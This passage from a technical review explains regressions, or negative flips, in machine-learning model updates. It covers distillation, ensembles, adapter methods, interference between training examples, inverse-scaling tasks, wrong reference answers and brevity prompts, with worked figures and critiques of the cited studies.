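3. If all the answers to a reviewed problem are correct, remove it from the queue. Otherwise, train on the mixture of right and wrong answers and put the problem at the back of the queue.

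Reviews make up about 2% of the training problems and add about 3% to the running time. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 57.88% for the original model, 60.25% after GRPO and 64.06% after GRPO with ReMind. Three more ReMind runs with new seeds averaged 64.18% and differed by less than 0.1 points. Qin and colleagues do not report repeated runs of plain GRPO, so the effect of the seed on the baseline is unknown. ReMind also improved two variants of GRPO, by 3.44 and 1.54 points.

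Keeping the model from forgetting problems it has mastered may explain only part of ReMind's improvement. When Qin and colleagues had the model review problems picked at random from everything it had already seen, accuracy reached 62.92%, a gain over GRPO 70% as large as ReMind's. Picking at random from mastered problems gave slightly less, 62.40%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing some problems again, whether or not the model had mastered them. But training for a second epoch was not a substitute for ReMind. On the validation set, two epochs of GRPO ended at 49.7%, compared with 53.9% for one epoch with ReMind.

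Models can still fail problems that have left the queue. Of the problems that had left by step 200, the model trained with ReMind failed 11.5% on a later check of 16 answers per problem, and the model trained with plain GRPO failed 15.3%. The comparison is biased towards ReMind, because problems were included only if its model had got them right. The difference in reliability may also be small. If all the problems had the same success probability, these failure rates would correspond to about 0.992 per answer with ReMind and 0.990 without it.

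## Answers that break when one model version replaces another

Successive released versions of a model may differ in design, data and training method all at once, unlike checkpoints from one run. Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work, which is unrelated to regression to the mean. They catch regressions by running the same tests on every new version, and a failed test usually leads them to code they can repair. A neural network has no such piece of code, because all of its answers depend on the same weights.

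### The first measured flip rates

Yan and colleagues brought the term to image classifiers in 2020. They trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet and got almost the same error rate (30.24% and 30.29%), but on 6.4% of the images the first network was right and the second was wrong. Upgrades to ResNet-50 (4.9%) and the more accurate DenseNet-161 (4.0%) had lower rates than this retraining. Adding 500 new classes to a network trained on 500 gave the highest rate, 8.1%. The added classes made the task harder, and accuracy on the old classes also fell by more than 4 points.

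Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) did the same for language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and then replaced it with other models of the same period. The table shows their results on MNLI, averaged over five seeds. BERT-base had an accuracy of 83.8%.

| Replacement | Accuracy | Negative flip rate | Negative flip impact |
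|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, new seed | 83.6% | 3.6% | 22% |
| BERT-large | 86.1% | 4.0% | 28% |
| RoBERTa-base (improved pretraining) | 87.6% | 2.6% | 21% |
| ELECTRA-base (different pretraining task) | 88.9% | 3.5% | 31% |
| ALBERT-base (different design) | 85.3% | 5.2% | 35% |

The last column gives the impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, and is calculated from the other two columns. BERT-large gets 13.9% of the items wrong and its negative flips are 3.95% of all items, so its impact is 3.95 / 13.9, or 28%. If the two models' errors were independent, the impact would be 84%, the old model's accuracy. Cai and colleagues, who introduced the measure, found values of up to about 30% in grammatical parsing and similar tasks.

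On QQP, BERT-large was only 0.35 points more accurate than BERT-base, but 2.8% of the items went from right to wrong, eight times the gain in accuracy. Changing only the random seed made 2.3% go from right to wrong. Over seven GLUE tasks, the average rate of such changes, called the negative flip rate, was 4.6% for BERT-large and 4.3% for a retrained BERT-base, so retraining the same model broke nearly as many answers as upgrading to the larger one.

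### Copying the old model where it was right

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. With the old model as the teacher, it reduces negative flips, but it can also pass on the old model's mistakes and so prevent positive flips. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which gives more weight to training examples that the old model classifies correctly. It adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

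penalty = λ × sum over all examples of (α + β × *r*) × *D*

Here *r* is 1 if the old model gets the example right and 0 otherwise. *D* is the distance between the two models' outputs, for example half the sum of the squared differences between their raw scores, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Yan and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 5, so the penalty for the same disagreement is six times as large on an example the old model got right as on one it got wrong.

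Suppose the old network gives three classes the raw scores 4, 1 and 0, and the new one gives them 2, 3 and 0. Then *D* is ½ × (2² + 2² + 0²), or 4. If the first class is correct, the old network was right, and the penalty with λ = 1 is 24. Otherwise the penalty is 4.

In the experiment with two ResNet-18 networks, this reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate by 0.2 points. Ordinary distillation, with β = 0, reduced them only to 3.9%. Setting α to zero, so that the new network copied the old one only where the old one was right, worked even less well (5.3%). Yan and colleagues argue that the new network has to learn how the old one behaves on all the examples. Setting β very high, at 20, brought negative flips back up to 6.9% and raised the error rate by 3 points.

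Copying the old model reduces accuracy more when the new model is much better than the old one. In the change from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, focal distillation reduced negative flips from 4.9% to 2.9% and reduced the 4.4-point accuracy gain by about half a point. In another test, the new network was larger and had twice as much training data. Negative flips fell from 3.6% to 2.3%, but the new network's error rate rose from 23.8% to 28.6%, which cancelled about 40% of its improvement over the old one.

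Xie and colleagues arrived at a similar penalty by trying to minimise the training loss while keeping the negative flip rate below a fixed limit. Training can't enforce that limit directly, because the rate counts whole flips and a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't affect it. They therefore replaced the rate with the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities, and turned the limit into a penalty on examples where the new model currently makes a negative flip.

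The average flip rate over the seven tasks fell from 4.3% to 3.0% for a retrained BERT-base and from 4.6% to 2.9% for BERT-large. Average accuracy rose by more than a percentage point for both, although the distilled models also trained for more epochs. But on MNLI, the retrained BERT-base's flip rate was higher with the penalty (4.3%) than without it (3.6%).

### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines the answers of several models trained with different seeds. It can reduce negative flips even though its members learn nothing from the old model. Suppose 70% of training runs produce a model that gets a given item right. If a model from one run replaces a model from another, the chance of a negative flip on that item is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. A majority vote of five independent models is right 84% of the time, so if the vote replaces the old model, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.16, or 11%.

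The vote slightly raises the chance of a negative flip on items that most runs get wrong. If only 30% of runs get an item right, the vote is wrong 84% of the time, and the chance of a negative flip rises from 21% to 25%. But the vote lowers that chance by more on items that most runs get right, and accurate models have more of those items.

Yan and colleagues used ensembles of 16 networks for both the old and the new version. With ResNet-18, this reduced negative flips from 6.4% for single networks to 1.7%, and the error rate from 30% to 26%. As they added networks, accuracy soon levelled off, but negative flips kept falling. However, all 16 networks have to process every image, and the developer has to have used an ensemble for the old version too, which is rare.

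Xie and colleagues tested the more usual case, in which the old version is a single model. A majority vote of five models reduced average flips from 4.3% to 1.9% for a retrained BERT-base, but only from 4.6% to 3.6% for BERT-large. Distillation did better for BERT-large. Averaging over seeds removes differences that vary from run to run, but not those that all BERT-large models share.

The shared differences can be large, as Xie and colleagues found with tests built from sentence templates. Each test had 500 pairs of sentences, and the model had to decide whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing. On one test that involved switching between active and passive voice, BERT-base made almost no errors, but an average of 95.5% of the pairs were negative flips, meaning that BERT-base got them right and BERT-large got them wrong. Ensembles lowered this only to 65%. Distillation lowered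 it to 24%, but its results varied greatly between seeds.

One can also train many models and run only one. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned 20 BERT-base models on a paraphrase task and used half of the test items to pick the "centric" one, which caused the fewest negative flips on average when it replaced each of the others. On the other half, its negative flip rate was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for a typical model and 3.1% for an ensemble. However, each half had only about 200 items, and the chosen model was 2 percentage points more accurate than a typical one, which tends to reduce negative flips anyway.

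### A compatibility adapter for language models

Companies often adapt one large language model to many tasks by training a small LoRA adapter for each. When the underlying model changes, they have to retrain every adapter, and each retraining can break answers. *MUSCLE* proposes an extra round of training for this situation:

1. Train a task adapter for the new model in the usual way.
2. Make a copy of it, the compatibility adapter, and continue training the copy on the same task data.
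3. At each token where the copy predicts the correct next token, train it to match the probabilities of the new model with its ordinary adapter.
4. At each token where the copy is wrong, train it to match the old model's probabilities instead.

The old model therefore influences the new one only where the new one still fails. This also makes the new model more likely to repeat the old model's mistakes instead of making different ones, which the paper presents as an advantage for users who have learned to work around the old mistakes. Only the new model and the compatibility adapter run after training, so the method adds training time but no extra computation per query.

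The best result was on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Without the method, the change from Llama 1 to Llama 2 left accuracy at 73% and broke 10.3% of the items. With it, 6.1% broke, a reduction of 40%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Part of that reduction reflects the higher accuracy, but the error rate fell by 24%, so negative flips fell proportionally more than errors overall. The paper suggests that accuracy rose because the adapter combines the knowledge of both models, but the additional training may also have contributed.

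The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell in the last column gives the negative flip rate and then the accuracy with the compatibility adapter.

| Update | Accuracy | Negative flip rate | Share of old right answers lost | With MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% to 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% | 10.6% / 31.8% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% to 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% | 7.6% / 36.7% |
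| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% | 4.2% / 50.7% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 59% | 2.0% / 27.0% |

The smaller the gain in accuracy, the more answers broke, and the same tendency appeared on HellaSwag. The paper presents this as a general finding, but the rate in the last row is low because Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems, so an update could break no more than that. Phi 1 lost 59% of its right answers, a larger share than any other model in the table.

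That row also shows a limit of the method, since copying from such a weak model lowered accuracy by 3 points and barely changed the number of negative flips. On HellaSwag, the adapter increased the flips between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2 from 3.1% to 3.3%. The method also requires both versions to use the same token vocabulary, so it can't be used for updates such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

### Protecting old answers when a model gains new options

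A later paper, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), studies image classifiers that gain new classes when updated. Adding classes reduces the margin by which the correct class wins, so a slight change can flip the answer.

The method adds a bonus *k* to the raw score of every new class during training. Suppose "cat" is an old class and "dog" a new one, and a photograph of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". With *k* = 4, the score for "dog" counts as 7 in the training loss, so the network has to learn to score "cat" more than 4 points above "dog". The network keeps this larger margin when the bonus is removed after training.

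The network does worse on the new classes as a result, because the bonus let it classify them correctly with weaker evidence. Ricci and colleagues compensate with focal distillation from two teachers: the old model, and a second new model trained on all the classes without a bonus. The table shows the results of replacing a ResNet-18 that covered 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 that covered all 1,000. Negative flips are given as a share of the test images from the old classes.

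| Method | Negative flips | Error rate, all classes | Extra new models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.1% | 26.4% | 0 |
| Focal distillation | 5.2% | 26.0% | 0 |
| ELODI | 4.3% | 24.4% | 8 |
| Margin preserving training | 3.8% | 25.0% | 1 |

ELODI, an earlier method, distils an ensemble into a single network. Margin preserving training broke fewer answers than ELODI and used far less computation, though ELODI was slightly more accurate overall. A developer also has to tune the bonus for each dataset, and Ricci and colleagues used 4 for CIFAR-100 and 1.5 for ImageNet.

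Teaching a language model to decline to answer can also break answers it previously got right. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, fine-tuned a vision-language model on multiple-choice questions, then compared ways of teaching it to choose "none of the above" when no option fits. One existing method lowered accuracy on 5,626 ordinary questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but it made 62 right answers wrong and corrected 41 wrong ones.

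Zhang sets a limit on negative flips in advance. A simple classifier estimates from the model's first token whether a question is answerable, and the system replaces the answer with "none of the above" if the estimate is below a threshold. Zhang chose the threshold on separate questions so that at most 0.5% of them would lose a right answer. On the 5,626 test questions, the system lost eight right answers, and the share of unanswerable questions on which it correctly declined rose from 55% to 74%. The classifier's default threshold would have raised that share to 92% but lost 298 right answers. The system can only withdraw answers, so it cannot correct a wrong answer to an answerable question.

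### Six updates of open language models

Sheng and Lu measured regressions in real updates where nobody had tried to prevent them. They compared five pairs of consecutive model versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one greedy answer per model. Two of the six benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short programming tasks. The table gives the share of questions the old model answered correctly that the new model got wrong.

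| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| HumanEval | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |
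| **Average accuracy gain (points)** | **4** | **6** | **7** | **9** | **20** |

Every update raised average accuracy, but on all six benchmarks each new version also failed some questions that the old one had answered correctly. The most extreme case was Mistral on MATH, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, even though accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The two versions therefore solved largely different problems. Some of those failures may be formatting errors, since the grading looked for the final result in a particular format.

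The GPQA figures are weak evidence of real losses. Qwen2.5 got only 33% of those questions right, and under the know-or-guess model, guessing alone would break about 17% of all the questions. Only 14% actually broke, and the other four pairs were also below their guessing baselines. On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation for Qwen2.5 gives about 6%, but 12% of the questions broke. Cacioli repeatedly sampled the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 updates on MMLU-Pro and also found more large shifts than chance would explain.

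### Which answers are likely to break

A developer who can't prevent regressions might still predict them. The obvious candidates are items that the old model answered correctly but with low confidence. Sheng and Lu tested how well the old model's low confidence distinguished negative flips from answers that stayed correct. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, 0.54 to 0.70 on mathematics, and 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, where it was often close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

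Sheng and Lu suggest that the difference comes from the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so a narrow lead for one option is a direct sign that the answer could change. A program has many tokens, and any one of them can make it fail, even if the model was confident on average. The old model's confidence also doesn't reflect what the developer changed. One update they included, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, had a much larger gain than the others, raising average accuracy by 29 points. For that update, the AUC on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so the answers that broke tended to be ones the old model had been confident about.

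The new model's confidence was the best single predictor on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On MATH and programming tasks, adding a comparison of the two models often helped. One such signal, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Adding it to confidence raised the AUC on MATH by 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the five updates. The HumanEval results are very uncertain because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips. Combining several comparison signals rarely improved on the best one.

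These AUCs come from items that the old model got right, but in normal use nobody knows which those are. Over all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUC of the new model's confidence drops to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new model may be wrong, but the old model was also wrong on many of these questions, so those answers did not break when the model was replaced.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of queries back to the old model. They show three cases, each with the signal that compares the two versions:

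| Update and benchmark | Negative flips repaired | Repaired using the new model's confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 |

Choosing queries at random would repair about 10%. The old model restores some lost answers but also brings back errors that the update had fixed, so accuracy rises only if the restored answers outnumber the returning errors. In the Llama case, the old model repaired eight programs and broke eight others again. Only Gemma showed a clear gain, with five programs repaired and about two newly broken. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse. Keeping the old model available adds cost, and the comparison signals require running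 both models on every query and having access to their internal probabilities.

### Commercial models that grade search results

Few public studies compare commercial models released in 2026 item by item. Besides Xu and Wu's tests of three GPT versions, the main one is Yu and colleagues' October 2026 study of relevance judging. The models they tested graded passages on a scale from 0 to 3, and an answer counted as right only if it matched the human grade exactly. The commercial models all came from smaller, cheaper lines such as Gemini Flash and GPT Mini.

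They used the same two prompts for every version. With UMBRELA, the model gives a grade directly. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers each question on a prepared list, then converts the ratings into a grade.

The paper's regression rates fit its accuracy figures only if they are shares of all judgments, not of previously correct ones as the paper's wording suggests. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of judgments, and going back would break 21.8%. The 15.1-point difference matches the rise in accuracy of about 15 points, as the identity for positive and negative flips requires. The last column of the table converts the rates into shares of the old model's right answers, using average accuracy on the two collections of queries.

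| Update | Prompt | Accuracy | Negative flip rate | Share of old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 48% to 49% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 53% to 58% | 5.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 43% to 50% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 49% to 53% | 11.5% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | UMBRELA | 59% to 46% | 22.6% | 38% |
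| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 58% to 37% | 28.0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 45% to 48% | 11.5% | 26% |

Whether an update improves accuracy can depend on the prompt. GPT-5 Mini was 21 points less accurate than GPT-4o Mini with UMBRELA but nearly 4 points more accurate with EXAM. Yu and colleagues suggest that a detailed list of questions makes judgments less stable in small updates but more stable in large ones. Qwen is a counterexample to the claim about large updates. With EXAM, accuracy fell from 52% for Qwen 2.5 to 17% for Qwen 3, then rose to 63% for Qwen 3.5.

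Many of the broken judgments probably reflect a change in how strictly the model grades, not a worse understanding of the passages. With UMBRELA, Qwen 3 matched the exact human grade less often than Qwen 2.5, but its grades correlated better with the human ones on both collections (0.55 against 0.54, and 0.53 against 0.45). A model that consistently grades one step lower than people can rank passages well and still miss most of the exact grades. A revised prompt might correct that without retraining.

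Chance probably explains little of the larger losses. All the models ran at a temperature of zero, and the low rate of broken judgments between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash suggests that random variation in that family breaks at most about 2% of them. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs three times and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, but single judgments could have varied more, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

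To find out what went wrong, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions on thousands of broken judgments. With UMBRELA, the most common fault (31%) was giving too much weight to one detail of the passage. With EXAM, a third of the failures came from grading marginally relevant passages as irrelevant, and in another 18% the final grade contradicted the model's own reasoning. They checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the models they were examining.

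## Why an example gets worse

Some correct answers are lost by chance in sampling or training. If repeated runs rule that out, there are four main explanations. Training on other data may have damaged the model's ability to answer. The old model may have been right for the wrong reason. The reference answer may be wrong. Or the new model may be able to answer correctly but respond in a form that leads to a mistake or that the scoring program parses incorrectly. Several of these can affect the same item, but a developer can test for each one.

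### Interference from other training examples

A short calculation shows how far a training step on one batch of examples moves the answer to another input, given that all inputs share the same weights. Let θ be the weights, *m* the item's margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score), *L* the loss on the batch and η the learning rate. One step changes the weights to

θ′ = θ − η∇*L*

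The gradient ∇*L* lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it lowers the loss. For a small step, the margin changes by its own gradient times the change in the weights:

*m*(θ′) ≈ *m*(θ) + ∇*m* · (θ′ − θ) = *m*(θ) − η × (∇*m* · ∇*L*)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the inner product is positive, the step that improves the batch makes the item worse. With a margin of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1 and an inner product of 4, the new margin is 0.3 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.1, and the answer flips from right to wrong. The same drop would leave an item that started at 0.5 with a margin of 0.1, so its answer would stay right.

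In a linear classifier with two classes, the size of the inner product is the similarity of the two inputs times the gap between the batch example's label and the model's prediction. The inner product of 4 could come from a similarity of 5 and a gap of 0.8, which is the gap when the model gives the batch example's label a probability of only 0.2. It is positive if the item and the batch example have different labels. If the labels match, it is −4 and the margin rises to 0.7. An item is therefore most at risk from a similar example that has a different label and that the model has not yet learned.

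Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the same kind of formula for deep networks, with one factor for similarity, one for the gap and one that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Similarity here means how much the two inputs' scores depend on the same weights in the same way. In a test on handwritten digits, one large step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly changed the prediction for a 0. For much of training, the strongest effects stayed largely between the same digits, so such effects can add up over many steps. They faded toward the end of training.

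The gap changes much faster than the similarity, which explains the odd path of mislabelled training examples. In Ren's experiments, the prediction for such an example first moved towards its true class, because many similar, correctly labelled examples pulled it there. Once the network had learned those, their gaps shrank and they stopped pulling. The mislabelled example's own label then pulled its prediction towards the wrong class. By the same formula, that late pull should also worsen correct predictions on similar test items, which would fit Stern and Weinshall's finding that test accuracy dips while a network memorises wrong labels.

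In language models, the formula applies to every token of a response. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts and tracked how likely various replies became. Rephrased versions of the trained answer became more likely at first and then less likely. But the answer to one training question kept becoming more likely as a reply to a different one. They suggest this may be why fine-tuned models use facts from one answer in another. They measured probabilities, though, and a wrong reply can become more likely without ever becoming the model's answer.

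Ren and Sutherland also study direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If it runs for too long, even the preferred responses can become less likely. They trace this to the part of the update that makes the rejected response less likely. Under GRPO, old answers can get worse for a different reason. A problem the model always solves adds nothing to the update, so it doesn't help preserve the correct answer.

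### Forecasting which answers will break

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, measured interference between single examples. They took models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned each on one question it had got wrong, and retested it on 3,600 examples from its earlier training. After they changed FLAN-T5's answer to a question about research methods, for example, the model failed an unrelated item that asked whether two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates.

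| Raw score on the weight-loss item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Duplicates" (correct) | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| "Not" | −2.30 | −2.56 |
| **Margin** | **0.07** | **−0.07** |

On the research question, the scores of the same two words had fallen by 3.8 and 3.4, which made no difference because neither word was a likely answer. Only 8% to 11% of each fall carried over to the weight-loss item, but its margin was so small that even this made a difference.

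Between 1% and 10% of the earlier examples broke in these experiments. Jin and Ren compared several methods for forecasting which ones would break, using the F1 score, which is 100 if a method flags every broken example and no others. On BART0, the smallest model, with all weights trainable, a simple rule that flags examples that other corrections have often broken scored 55.8. A method that also used information about what the model was learning scored 67.2. On the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5, the scores were 48.4 and 51.5. Much of the risk therefore comes from the example itself, regardless of what the model learns next.

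The forecasts still helped reduce forgetting. After BART0 learned a series of corrections, its accuracy on the earlier examples fell by 9.3% of its original value. Mixing random old examples into training reduced the drop to 5.8%, and mixing in the examples forecast to be forgotten reduced it to 1.6%.

The one-step formula poorly predicts how much an example's loss will change over a whole fine-tuning run. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned language models on one new task at a time and measured how much the loss rose on documents from pretraining. For a model with one billion parameters, the inner product of the gradients had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual rise. Using the real change in the weights instead of the new task's gradient gave a correlation of about zero. The formula assumes that gradients stay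 constant, but they change over a long run.

Jin and Ren got better results with a much cruder description, in which they gave each document one number for fragility and each task one number for how much damage it does, then multiplied the two. This could explain more than half of the variation in the OLMo models, a family of open language models. Newer and more capable models needed more complicated descriptions, so their losses depend more on the particular combination of task and document.

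Interference is thus certain to happen in a single step, but it is hard to prove that it caused the loss of a particular answer over thousands of steps. To test this directly, one can return to a checkpoint from before the answer was lost and repeat the training without the suspect data. If the model then retains the answer across several seeds, that data caused it to be lost. This test works only within one model's training run. No training step leads from a small model to a separately trained large one, so interference can't directly explain why the large model fails on an example that the small one gets right.

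### Right for the wrong reason

A weak model can get an item right through a lucky guess, a fixed preference for one answer or a shortcut. When a better model drops the habit without fully mastering the task, the right answer goes too. The clearest cases come from a contest to find inverse scaling, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 tasks on which language models tended to get worse with more training compute. They propose four causes:

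| Cause | What larger models do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Repeat familiar text instead of following the prompt | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" |
| Unwanted imitation | Copy mistakes that are common in human writing | Judge a simple logical argument |
| Distractor task | Do an easier task that resembles the real one | Say what a beagle is *not* |
| Misleading examples | Follow an accidental pattern in the prompt's solved examples | Judge a bet whose odds and outcome disagree |

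The logic task, Modus Tollens, shows that a high score can mean little. In one item, the premises are that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The conclusion is that John doesn't have a pet, and the model has to answer whether this is correct. The right answer is "yes", as it is for all 1,236 items. In most model families, the smaller models scored close to 100% and the larger ones close to 0%.

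A program that always printed "yes" would score 100% on this test, and one that always printed "no" would score zero. If half of the conclusions had been invalid, both programs would have scored 50% and the decline would have disappeared. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and suggest that larger models copy a common human error in logic. But a simple switch in preference from "yes" to "no" could produce the same scores. Either way, the scores are poor evidence that the small models could reason and the large ones had lost the skill.

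The beagle question comes from NeQA, a set of two-option questions with "not" added. McKenzie and colleagues describe up to three stages on this task. Small models can't do it and answer at random. Larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but overlook the "not", so they confidently choose the wrong option. A model that also handles the "not" correctly would get the question right.

Suppose a model knows the relevant fact with probability *k* and, when it does, takes in the "not" with probability *n*. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the fact, its accuracy is (1 − *k*)/2 + *k* × *n*. With invented values, the three stages look like this:

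| Model | *k* | *n* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.9 | 88% |

Between the small and medium models, 41% of the items (0.5 × 0.82) would go from right to wrong, and the small model's right answers on those items were all guesses. The medium model has learned more facts but scores much worse.

Small models sometimes succeed for reasons other than luck. On a task called Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually do so, perhaps because they have weaker expectations about spelling, while larger ones more often correct the mistake. In two model families, training the models to follow instructions made accuracy fall more steeply with size.

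To test whether an old checkpoint's correct answer came from a shortcut, one can change the item so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, for example by making the logical conclusion invalid or moving the correct option to another letter. If the old checkpoint fails the new version, it never had the ability the original item seemed to show. If training on other data destroyed a real ability, the old checkpoint should pass both versions.

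### Declines that reverse in larger models

Some of these declines turned into U-shaped curves when researchers tested larger models. On Modus Tollens, accuracy rose again for the two largest models in Google's PaLM family but stayed below that of the smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and also did well on a task about choosing useful new information, on which every other model family had ended up below chance.

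However, GPT-4 scored below chance on the task with the altered quotations, and worse than every GPT-3 model. On another task, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences while ignoring any commands inside them. They improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute and then got worse, apparently because they had become good enough at following instructions to obey the commands they were meant to ignore. So a trend among smaller models, whether up or down, doesn't reliably predict how larger ones will perform.

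McKenzie and colleagues report results only up to GPT-4 in 2023, and cover only five of the tasks for that model. Their results can't show whether models from 2025 and 2026 still fail the tasks that GPT-4 failed. The same mechanism can affect other tasks, since any new ability that is only partly learned can replace a lucky or habitual right answer with a consistent mistake.

### Wrong reference answers

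Better models tend to lose points on items with wrong reference answers. McKenzie and colleagues note that a true-or-false test with all its labels switched would almost certainly show inverse scaling. They had people check a sample of at least 50 items from each winning task. The checkers agreed with 98% to 100% of the reference answers, so wrong labels can't explain the declines on these tasks.

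On ordinary benchmarks, a rising average can hide apparent losses caused by wrong labels. Suppose that the answer key to a yes-or-no test is wrong on 5% of items, and that a model's true accuracy rises from 60% to 95% without the model getting any item wrong that it used to get right. The measured accuracy rises from 59% to 90.5%. But on the mislabelled items, the share marked correct falls from 40% to 5%, so the model appears to get worse on 1.75% of the test when it has learned the right answers to those items.

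The faulty items also make up a growing share of the errors as models improve. They account for about 7% of the weaker model's apparent errors (3 of 41 points) and half of the stronger model's (4.75 of 9.5), and they would account for all of a perfect model's. Bad labels therefore matter more for a list of items that a strong model has lost than for its average score. They still seem to explain only a minority of such losses, since the human audits of BERT and of image-and-text models found that most of the labels were correct.

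A wrong answer in the training data can do lasting harm, because the model learns it. FLAN-T5's "correction" in the weight-loss example may be such a case. The question asked which option was *not* a type of research. The model chose "media release", and Jin and Ren trained it to say "behaviour study". A media release is an announcement, so the model's original answer looks right. If it was, the update replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and, as a side effect, caused an error on another question the model had answered correctly.

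To check for a wrong reference answer, one can show people the item and both models' existing answers, without saying which model gave which answer or what the reference answer is. If they prefer the new model's answer, the reference answer needs correcting. On a two-option item, correcting it turns the negative flip into a positive one.

### Longer answers and the brevity experiment

A change in how a model answers can also lower its score. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim) argues that large models often fail because they write too much. The study tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored those with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

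Hakim then gave these problems to three smaller and four larger models with three kinds of prompt: the original, one asking for a brief response, and one asking for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Smaller models | Larger models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief response | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

Asking the larger models for brief answers raised their accuracy by 26 points and cut their typical response from 197 tokens to 78. They overtook the smaller models on the mathematics and science problems.

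The 28.4-point gap is almost certainly an overestimate, because problems were included only if the smaller models led by more than 5 points. This selection also guarantees that all 115 gaps favour the smaller models, which the paper presents as a sign of a systematic effect. Significance tests on the same data are circular for the same reason.

The small number of large models makes this worse. The text mentions 11, but the list of models includes only four with 70 billion parameters or more, so a single wrong answer lowers the group's accuracy on a problem by 25 points. If every model, whatever its size, had an 85% chance of solving a certain problem, at least one of the four would fail it 48% of the time, and the problem could then easily qualify.

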